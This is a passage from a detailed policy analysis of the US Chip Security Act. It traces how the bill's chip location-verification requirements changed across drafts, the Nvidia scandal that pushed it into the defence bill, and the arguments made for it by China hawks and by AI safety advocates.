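The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new substitute by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had unsealed the Super Micro indictment a week earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the case gave the bill new urgency. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry, which helps to explain why the text had softened.

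The 2025 bills required a mechanism to check whether a chip was at the location in its licence application. The committee's text instead required it to check whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Huizenga's June amendment defines such destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, plus any others that Commerce names.

This suits delay-based verification, which can often rule out China without establishing which permitted country a chip is in. But a server that goes missing from Singapore and turns up in Malaysia may be on its way to Shenzhen, and a mechanism that checks only for China would not detect the diversion until the server arrived there.

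On 28 June, Huizenga filed the amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the defence bill then before the House. It adds an assessment that would come before the requirement. Commerce would start work on the day of enactment, consult industry and outside experts, and send Congress a report within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to propose. It would propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Commerce could vary the rules by region and by company, and would have to explain in them what happens in countries whose privacy laws restrict the movement of data.

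| | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Codes 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090 and 4A003.z, with close equivalents | Same codes; Commerce may narrow them to products marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips under export control | Codes 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related ones; data-centre products only |
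| Acts that trigger the duty | Export, reexport, in-country transfer | Same | Same | Same |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any mechanism on the product that verifies location | Audits, certifications by US companies, delay-based verification, others that Commerce accepts | Several options, including audits, attestations and location trackers | As in 2025 drafts, with certification also open to other entities that Commerce finds reliable |
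| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Reporting duty | Licence holders report credible information of a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Same | Final rule must require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Final rule may require such reports |
| Record of locations and end users | Optional; information from licence holders | Same | Optional; firms without licences must also answer requests | Optional; information from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips |
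| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year; includes workload verification and modifying smuggled chips; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate | Within two years in the August draft; those two topics gone; Commerce must still require enhancements | Within two years; Commerce may require enhancements | Within two years, then yearly for three years; Commerce may require enhancements |

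Although other changes weakened the Act, the 2026 texts strengthened its reporting duty. Under the 2025 bills, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, and a slow reply to a landmark would probably not count. Under the 2026 texts, a company must report if it cannot confirm a chip's location after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Without this duty, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

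The June amendment would also let Commerce demand information for its record from anyone involved in an exported chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution, whereas the 2025 bills allowed this only for licence holders. The wider group would include the distributors and resellers between Nvidia and the final user. TSMC, the manufacturer, could also have to provide information, but the mechanism requirements fall on designers such as Nvidia, and the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply them to a company that only fabricates chips.

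Other changes between March and June made the duties depend more on Commerce. The committee text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so Commerce would have little to enforce if it recommended little. The amendment also made a reporting requirement optional by changing what the final rule "includes" to what it "may include". A waiver would require 30 days' notice, a quantitative justification, and findings that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security.

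Politicians and the press usually describe a simpler requirement than the one in the later House texts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, told its followers the day before the committee vote that chips would need "location verification mechanisms before export". Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", according to Eastland. The May 2025 bills would have come close to requiring this. Under the later House texts, Commerce could decide, for example, that an audit in Malaysia was enough for a particular customer and require no tracking function on the chip. Eastland's summary of the measure bound for the defence bill, "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", is more accurate.

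*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the March text, projects that the Act would require ten more full-time employees and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The employees would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list inspecting foreign data centres among their tasks, nor does it include a landmark network. If Commerce relied on audits, companies or their contractors would presumably have to carry out most of them. The office also classed the duty on unlicensed firms to answer questions as a private-sector mandate, but expected it to cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which such mandates require special notice to Congress.

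### Chips in the United States and kill switches

Each version attaches its main duty to chips that go abroad or change hands there. The June amendment refers to products exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country", which would not include a server shipped from an American factory to an American data centre. Unlike the 2025 texts, the amendment also states that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to apply the requirements "to any covered integrated circuit products in the United States".

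That is weaker than a ban. It stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to regulate domestic chips, but it does not forbid Commerce to regulate them under another law, and the amendment expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The main duty probably limits Commerce more, since the department would struggle to use the Act against a transaction the Act does not cover.

One clause lets Commerce "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products" without specifying that the products must be abroad. But the powers listed on either side of it, to check locations and to demand information, concern exported chips, so the Act would provide very weak support for a register of chips in the United States.

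The May 2025 bills did not mention kill switches, but they included a study of modifying smuggled chips, which could have covered them. Every version offered since then as a House defence-bill amendment has included a clause on mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Under the June wording, the Act does not direct Commerce to require such mechanisms, physical changes to hardware for location verification, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

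Commerce thus does not have to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid it from doing so. It is doubtful whether the Act would give Commerce that power. The June amendment allows it to require "enhanced" mechanisms after its later study, which can include any method for preventing unauthorised use. But the mechanisms the amendment lists all show where a chip is or who controls it, and a switch that turns the chip off shows neither. A company ordered to install one under the Act would therefore have a good argument in court. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) takes the simpler view that the Act would reveal where chips are but not allow anyone to disable them. It also reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require chips to check an operating licence before running.

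### The route into the defence bill

Two days after Huizenga filed his June amendment, it suffered a setback that had little to do with chips: the House voted 198 to 224 against the resolution that would have opened debate on the defence bill and several others (House Rules Committee, *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

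The Act entered the final negotiations through the Senate version of the defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by early November this version contained three measures on chips and China: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports and includes rules on Chinese companies' remote use of chips overseas. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration had commented on the package but had not endorsed it.

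Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then admitted to an extramarital affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed who is not related to him. According to press reports, US intelligence had identified her as a Chinese spy. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the espionage allegations unfounded and said they were intended to smear Beijing. Jensen Huang later told congressional investigators in writing that he had never believed she was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

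Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was already under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China, Infobae reports, citing NBC News. The company said it complied with export law and would cooperate with the authorities. *The New York Times* reported that the case had moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials.

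Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. President Trump said he had pressed the directors to do it. The reinstatement annoyed members of both parties. Cotton responded by calling on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker in January, wanted "ironclad" provisions in the defence bill, as Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. Huang had claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 1 December, during nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. He maintained that the company had never knowingly sold to a smuggler. The Business Times cites Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, as the source for the admission.

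House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three bills. The only approval still needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export-control legislation. Scott gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang as the witness.

The scandal did not create the support for the Act, which was already in the Senate's defence bill when Huang resigned and had won a unanimous committee vote eight months earlier. But such measures are often dropped in final negotiations, as a different chip bill had been a year before, partly because of Nvidia's lobbying. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the scandal had won the Act more backing among his colleagues. That seems the most likely effect, because it became awkward to be seen helping Nvidia remove the provision. Republicans also had a reason to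 settle the terms in December, as The Business Times points out, because Democrats would control both chambers from January.

On the morning of the hearing, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Scott's approval presumably raises that figure. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in it because he wants the military funding.

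### Weak inspections and slow deadlines

Some of the Act's sympathisers think the compromises went too far. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee text lists "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no experience in law, but the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case support her point.

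The wording allows Commerce to fix the problem. A periodic audit can be unannounced, and the June amendment lets the department verify a chip's location in any manner it considers appropriate. But the Act does not require Commerce to fix it. A department that wanted to be lenient with exporters could approve a schedule of announced visits and claim to have met the requirement.

Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. If Trump signs the defence bill in December 2026 and the June timetable is kept, Commerce's first report would be due in July 2027, its proposed rules in September and the requirement itself in December. The study of enhanced mechanisms could take until December 2028. Commerce would then have up to two more years, or four years from enactment, to require any of them, but it might never do so because the committee changed "shall" to "may".

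A year seems generous for the technology, given the H100 prototype and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, but less so for the department, whose overstretched staff have to consult the public, deal with foreign privacy laws and choose among several methods. Under the original 180-day deadline, the rule would probably have been late or careless. The four-year wait for enhancements is harder to defend, since smugglers could use that time to learn how to defeat the first generation of checks.

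There is also a gap for chips that are already abroad. The duty applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a product, so a server that was in Johor before the rule took effect, and that stays with the same owner for the same use, would seem to need no mechanism. Commerce could still look for it, because its power to verify ownership and location covers any chip that "has been exported". The main tool for those older chips would be the record of locations and end users, which Rehman thinks Commerce should have to keep. She is right, because without a record BIS would not know which chips to look for, and much of the rest of the Act would be hard to enforce.

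## The China hawks' case: enforcement abroad without new rules at home

The Act's main sponsors present it as a way to enforce existing export controls. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate bill. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the House bill with Bill Huizenga. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and at the Foundation for American Innovation support the Act on similar grounds. These sponsors and analysts all want to keep the best American chips away from China, and most of them also want American companies to sell more chips to everyone else.

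The hawks' argument has four steps. First, export controls are worth little unless someone enforces them. Second, BIS cannot inspect enough sites to enforce them. Third, chip sellers can check their chips' location cheaply. Fourth, buyers who pass the check can receive more chips, and sooner. The first two steps are well supported and the third is roughly right, but the fourth depends on a promise the government has not made.

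### Enforcement without an army of inspectors

On 20 March 2026, the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro charges, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick: "Every instance of chip smuggling undermines U.S. export policy" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They also listed earlier cases. One ring used straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of a hidden customer, and stripped Nvidia's labels from the chips. In another case, four men sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and the authorities arrested the ringleader days before he was due to become chief technology officer of a cloud company. Singapore's police raided more than 20 locations and charged three people over false paperwork.

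The letter also repeats a US official's claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Moolenaar's committee had already concluded that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, according to a committee press release carried by Asianet Newsable. Moolenaar argues that China's AI industry still relies heavily on American technology, so it would struggle to replace the smuggled chips.

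Some of these cases are only charges or investigations, and the DeepSeek claim comes from an official the letter does not name. The authorities also uncovered several of the cases without location checks. But the letter to Lutnick cites Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, as saying that what the bureau catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

Cotton and Huizenga argue that ordinary enforcement cannot keep up. They cite the Super Micro case, in which the accused allegedly used hair dryers to move labels onto the replica servers. The Foundation for American Innovation wants "scalable" enforcement, able to cover many more chips without a matching increase in staff. It also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. Both bills would have people outside BIS do work that the bureau lacks the staff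 to do.

This reasoning is strongest for delay-based verification. If a company chose audits, the shortage of inspectors would become its problem instead of BIS's.

On cost, the hawks point out that much of the technology exists. The Foundation says the H100 prototype took only a few weeks to build. Dorsey, writing for Heritage, notes that Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service, so only a requirement to use it is missing. Bill Foster, the Democrat who leads the House bill with Huizenga, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

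These accounts are better evidence that the check is possible than that it is cheap. Still, even the highest estimate of the landmark network's annual cost is less than 0.3% of the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that one customer, Megaspeed, imported. Chipmakers could easily afford it, though they might have to reassure customers who dislike the idea of a tracker.

Dorsey also likes that companies may choose their own method, which she describes as "autonomy over process while ensuring accountability". That helps make the Act acceptable to conservatives who usually distrust new federal mandates.

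### Verification as a way to sell more

Some supporters of export controls present the Act as a way to expand exports. When Cotton introduced the Senate bill, he said its security measures would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). In his original bill, Huizenga expressed the hope of "opening the door for more international partners to receive streamlined and larger shipments". The Foundation for American Innovation goes further and calls the Act essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology.

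In this argument, an honest cloud company in Malaysia and a front for smugglers may send BIS similar paperwork for a licence. If BIS cannot tell them apart, it has reason to delay both, limit how much they can buy, or refuse them. A company whose chips have responded to a nearby landmark server for a year has a record that a front company would find hard to fake, so BIS could approve its next order faster and let it buy more.

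Location checks could allow more exports without adding to smuggling. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten chips sold to a country ends up in China. If BIS approved sales of 100,000 chips, it should expect smugglers to take 10,000. If location checks reduced the share to one in fifty, BIS could approve 500,000 and still expect to lose 10,000.

They also show that the hawks' two aims conflict. If BIS used the whole improvement to approve more sales, China would get as many smuggled chips as before. If it kept Nvidia's sales at 100,000, smuggling would fall by four fifths. BIS could also choose something in between. Cotton's claim would hold in all of these cases, since smuggling would never rise above its old level. But the Act would reduce China's supply only if BIS gave up some of the possible increase in sales.

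The hawks care about sales because they expect countries that buy American chips to adopt American software and services too. In their letter to Lutnick, Cotton and Huizenga wrote that the world's computing infrastructure "must be built on American technology". A country that cannot get Nvidia's chips might instead build its data centres around products from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Dorsey emphasises this point less. She treats verification as an addition to strict export controls and says it does not reduce the need for them.

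Some conservatives think the Act would reduce American chip sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the Act to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears that AI customers will also avoid American chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

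The satellite case shows that customers can leave. It is weaker evidence against location checks, because the 1998 law imposed a new licensing system, whereas most of the chips in question are already under export control. Huawei's figures are for China, where American controls and Beijing's policy limit Nvidia's sales, so they are little help in predicting what a buyer in Malaysia would do if its Nvidia chips had to report their location. The article also criticises the Chip Security Act together with two other bills that would restrict sales much more directly.

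### The missing fast track

No rule in force in early December 2026 appears to promise faster approval to buyers who verify the location of their chips. The 2025 bills didn't promise it either. Huizenga's hope of larger shipments was in the opening statement of Congress's views, which has no legal force. The binding part required Commerce to report each year for three years and to include "any recommendations" for letting chips with approved mechanisms go to more countries, so Commerce could have made none. Cotton's press release made this sound like a firmer duty to recommend more flexible controls every year.

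The August 2025 draft included incentives for better mechanisms, so it came closer to entitling a particular buyer to quicker approval, but it would not have done so. Congress did not pass it.

In an October 2025 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton suggested a trial in Malaysia, proposing that American and Malaysian officials develop "priority customs clearance procedures" for chips with anti-diversion mechanisms. These procedures would get shipments through customs faster but would not shorten the wait for a US licence.

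Under President Biden, BIS had already tried something much like the hawks' bargain. Its Data Center Validated End-User programme let approved foreign operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The approval that rebuilding.tech described, which was conditional on location verification, seems to have been part of this programme. The Trump administration has since abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It did so while repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing framework for AI chips. The administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

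The administration has been willing to relax controls in return for safeguards other than location verification. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on H200 sales to China, summarises conditions that include laboratory tests and customer screening but no location check. The rule eased treatment for buyers in China, whereas the hawks want easier treatment for trusted buyers elsewhere.

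The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres made things harder for some of those other buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved companies.

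The new requirements could eventually help the hawks' plan. By slowing normal approval, they give Malaysian buyers a stronger reason to accept location checks if BIS offers quicker approval in return. But a location check would not show whether a buyer rents its chips to Chinese companies, which is the main issue the November rule addresses.

### Why the hawks stop at the border

The hawks consider location verification a reasonable condition for an export licence because the United States does not owe anyone abroad an advanced chip, so it can ask for proof that the buyer has kept it. An American company that buys chips for use at home needs no such licence, and the hawks regard what it computes as its own business.

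The hawks also see computing inside the United States as a source of national strength. Dorsey argues that the country able to deploy the most advanced processors can train the most sophisticated AI models. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, its chairman, Brian Mast, said at the March vote that the Act was "about winning the AI Arms Race". Someone who thinks this way can consistently support strict checks on chips abroad and oppose anything that slows a data centre at home, because both policies widen the American lead.

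Sponsors rarely state this principle, but it fits the clause in Huizenga's June amendment that bars reading the Act as an order to regulate chips in the United States. The administration's November rule draws a similar line by nationality, since an American company can receive chips in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these exempt recipients must still report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the reporting duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. Either way, the government gets some information about American companies' chips abroad.

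Another, practical reason to treat the two places differently is that a remote check adds more abroad than at home. American investigators can get a warrant to search a building in Virginia, but in Johor they need the Malaysian government's help. Exempting domestic chips still leaves a gap, because a smuggler could buy a server for an American address, where the Act requires no mechanism, and secretly ship it to China. The principle also assumes that the main danger is China getting the chips, so it does little to address concerns about what an American company might build with them.

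### The AI Action Plan and what followed

The Trump administration took both positions in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers and speeding up permits for data centres at home. It also proposed "full stack AI export packages", which combine American chips, models and software for allied countries, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. CNAS described this as a shift from restricting American AI exports to promoting them.

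The same plan recommended that Commerce "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern". This recommendation requires nothing of chipmakers, although Defense One (2025) reported that the plan "imposes tracking requirements". Moolenaar and Huizenga, two of the Act's sponsors, both said the Act would advance the president's plan. According to Legis1, a site that covers legislation, this helps explain why Republicans wary of new Commerce mandates supported the Act.

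In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who co-wrote the plan, said officials were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Seven months later, Cotton and Huizenga were still asking Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards without waiting for Congress. The administration did not formally endorse the Act.

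The administration took a more active part in other measures. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, and Katten says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule that BIS issued. According to BIS's summary, that rule relies on licences, customer checks and reporting. The summary does not mention location verification.

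On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland reports can track the location of processors for US government audits. By then the administration had been exploring location verification for 16 months without requiring it, which gave the hawks a good reason to want a law. But the Act would still rely on the Commerce Department, which could have acted on the plan's recommendation at any time since July 2025.

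## The AI safety advocates' case: a first part of a wider verification system

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, whoever builds it. Safety groups support the Chip Security Act even though it would not apply to the domestic data centres of American companies, which are among the most likely to build advanced AI. They share some of the hawks' reasons, but they are also interested in what might follow the Act: a treaty with China, rules for American developers, or promises between companies that each side could check.

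### Smuggled chips, the American lead and practice

A government can apply rules to a chip only if it can find the chip and its owner. Avellar and Grunewald point out that smuggled chips are hard to track or reclaim, and they expect this to complicate future international agreements as well as export controls. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s to train a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capabilities. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025 is more than six times that. The smuggled chips probably have many owners, and frontier clusters have grown since O'Gara and colleagues wrote, but a treaty that missed the smuggled chips would still leave out a lot of computing power.

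The Act would also provide little oversight of the remaining chips, because a location check does not show how they are used. Safety advocates value the check because the government would already know a chip's owner and site if a later rule covered that chip.

They also want to protect the American lead in AI. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. The Fund describes this lead as an economic and military advantage, much as the hawks do, but other advocates value it because it gives developers time to test their models. American developers with a year's lead over their Chinese rivals could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, but with only a month's lead they would be under pressure to skip the tests.

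In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead in AI partly "to buy more time to manage risks". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a future in which strong export controls preserve that lead and very strong security stops anyone from stealing the trained models. The federal government could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without worrying that developers elsewhere would do the same work.

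The Act doesn't require anyone to use the lead this way. An American company with a longer lead could just as easily use it to build a bigger model. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models, but the American and Chinese governments have refused, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The argument based on the lead therefore depends on a second decision that the American government has not made.

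A more modest argument is that checking exported chips would provide practice for wider verification. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to "test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests that checks on exported chips may be "one of the earliest governance applications" of hardware verification. Starting early matters because most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey still need years of research and development. Running landmark servers for a few years would show how often chips at their declared locations fail to answer in time, how accurate the method is in Southeast Asia, and how owners try to cheat. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for overseas cloud providers may provide some of this experience before any law does.

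How much anyone learns would depend on choices the Act leaves to the Commerce Department. If most companies complied through audits and certifications, officials would gain experience with inspectors and paperwork but little with signals from chips. Inspectors would be useful under a treaty too, but a company's promise that it had counted its own chips would probably not satisfy a rival government. If companies kept the results private, the people designing a treaty might never see them.

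### Checking an agreement between governments

Advocates often mention several later uses of verification together, although these differ in who checks whom. Fist and colleagues, for example, want technology that enables agreements "between mutually distrustful parties", who could be governments or companies.

Under an international agreement, governments would check one another. Scher and Thiergart frame the problem as how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral deal. If the deal limited the size of training runs, they would proceed roughly as follows:

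1. Find the chips, either by watching the factories that make them or by having each country declare its chips and admit inspectors. Cameras or signals from the chips would then show whether they had moved.
2. Set aside the sites that could not support a large training run.
3. Check the other sites' records of what their chips have done, to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run.

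Location verification helps only with the first step, but the later steps depend on it, because nobody will check the records of an undeclared chip. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a treaty might have to cover sites with only about 5,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to cause less trouble for location checks than for methods that measure a whole training run, presumably because location checks verify each chip separately.

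O'Gara and colleagues also describe a different kind of agreement. They write that location checks "could underpin international agreements restricting access to advanced AI hardware" to those who develop AI responsibly. Members of such an agreement would mainly be checking outsiders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a similar proposal, in which members would verify that chips released to other countries were not being used maliciously. Checking outsiders is much closer to export control, so the Act would be better preparation for this kind of agreement than for a treaty with China.

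The Act's record of exported chips would be of limited use for verifying a treaty with China, because it would mostly cover chips in third countries. Those countries have only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figures. Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI development, wants Commerce to be required to keep the record, partly because it could be "super useful for treaty verification later". It could help with smuggled chips, because American officials could use a list of chips missing from Malaysia or Singapore to identify what China might fail to declare.

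Some proposals for a pause rely on the design of chips rather than their location. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Their proposal would reduce the need to track new chips, but the chips already in data centres could still train models, so someone would presumably still have to track them.

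### Rules inside the United States

A treaty with China would also affect American data centres, since China would hardly agree to a count of only its own chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal under which both countries would know where all the chips were. Buyers such as Google would have to register with the government, admit inspectors and get permission before reselling chips. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually the chips would have software that let either the United States or China halt them.

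Domestic compute oversight does not require a treaty. Scher and Thiergart mention this use most plainly: "Many verification mechanisms are applicable to both international and domestic regulation." They add that early work on verification could be crucial even if domestic regulation turns out to be enough. They wrote this six months before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, so they were not proposing to extend it.

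O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could produce signed measurements of how much computation they had done, which a regulator could compare with what a company reported. Their American example of a reporting rule is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump has since revoked the order.

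Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer. They have in mind foreign providers that buy American chips. An American regulator might also find such audits useful, but Avellar and Grunewald do not propose domestic oversight.

The location check itself would probably be less useful in the United States than abroad. The locations of large American data centres are rarely secret, so a domestic regulator would mainly want to know what the chips there had computed.

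### Assurance between companies

Suppose two AI companies each promise not to train a model above a certain size until they finish a set of safety tests. If one keeps the promise and the other secretly breaks it, the honest company falls behind. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which everyone races ahead because nobody can be sure the others will wait. They think verification could "counteract pressures to race", and they include commercial competitors among its possible users.

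The companies would need signed measurements of their training runs, much as a domestic regulator would, but the results could go to a rival or a trusted auditor instead of the government. A location check could help show that a company had counted all its chips, but not whether it had kept its promise. The companies could also start without waiting for Congress, whereas a regulator would need legal authority to demand the same information.

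### What the Action Fund tells Congress

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does not mention any of these three uses in its endorsement of the Act or in its two longer explanations. The endorsement describes location verification as a proven technology that works "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". In its reply to critics, the Action Fund says that the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Researchers who write about the wider family of mechanisms describe much stronger possibilities:

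| What the Action Fund says about location checks under the Act | What others say verification mechanisms could do later |
|---|---|
| A chip keeps working normally even after someone moves it | Chips could stop working in prohibited places, or need an operating licence that runs out after a set amount of computation (O'Gara and colleagues); the United States or China could halt them (Astral Codex Ten) |
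| A software update is enough | A secure processor could sit beside the chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Nobody can see what a chip is computing | A chip could sign measurements of its work or evidence about the data used in training (O'Gara and colleagues) |
| Companies control the checks and hold the data | Governments could register buyers and inspect data centres (Astral Codex Ten) |

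The accounts differ largely because the Action Fund is describing one bill and mainly one method, delay-based verification, while the researchers are describing what governments might want in future. O'Gara and colleagues say they want to create tools that developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use)". They also agree that some mechanisms might need only a software update. Stronger versions would take further work. AI Frontiers notes, for instance, that chips might need more extensive changes before they could securely shut themselves down outside a permitted area.

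Some supporters of the stronger versions are close to the Fund. One of O'Gara's co-authors, Will Hodgkins, was at the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation whose name the Fund shares. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has argued alongside Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that tracking chips and being able to disable them remotely are essential to international security. These links do not make the Fund's description of the Act wrong, but a member of Congress who read only those three documents would not learn that some researchers regard location checks as an early step towards stronger controls.

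The Action Fund overstates its case when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the Act only avoids requiring them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the original Senate bill's study of modifying smuggled chips as a route to a kill switch.

The Action Fund also says that companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which matches the 2025 drafts. The March 2026 committee text went further by requiring Commerce to make companies report whenever their checks failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted to a country such as China. The June amendment let Commerce decide whether to impose that rule. Every version lets Commerce keep its own record of where chips are.

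### Doubts on the safety side

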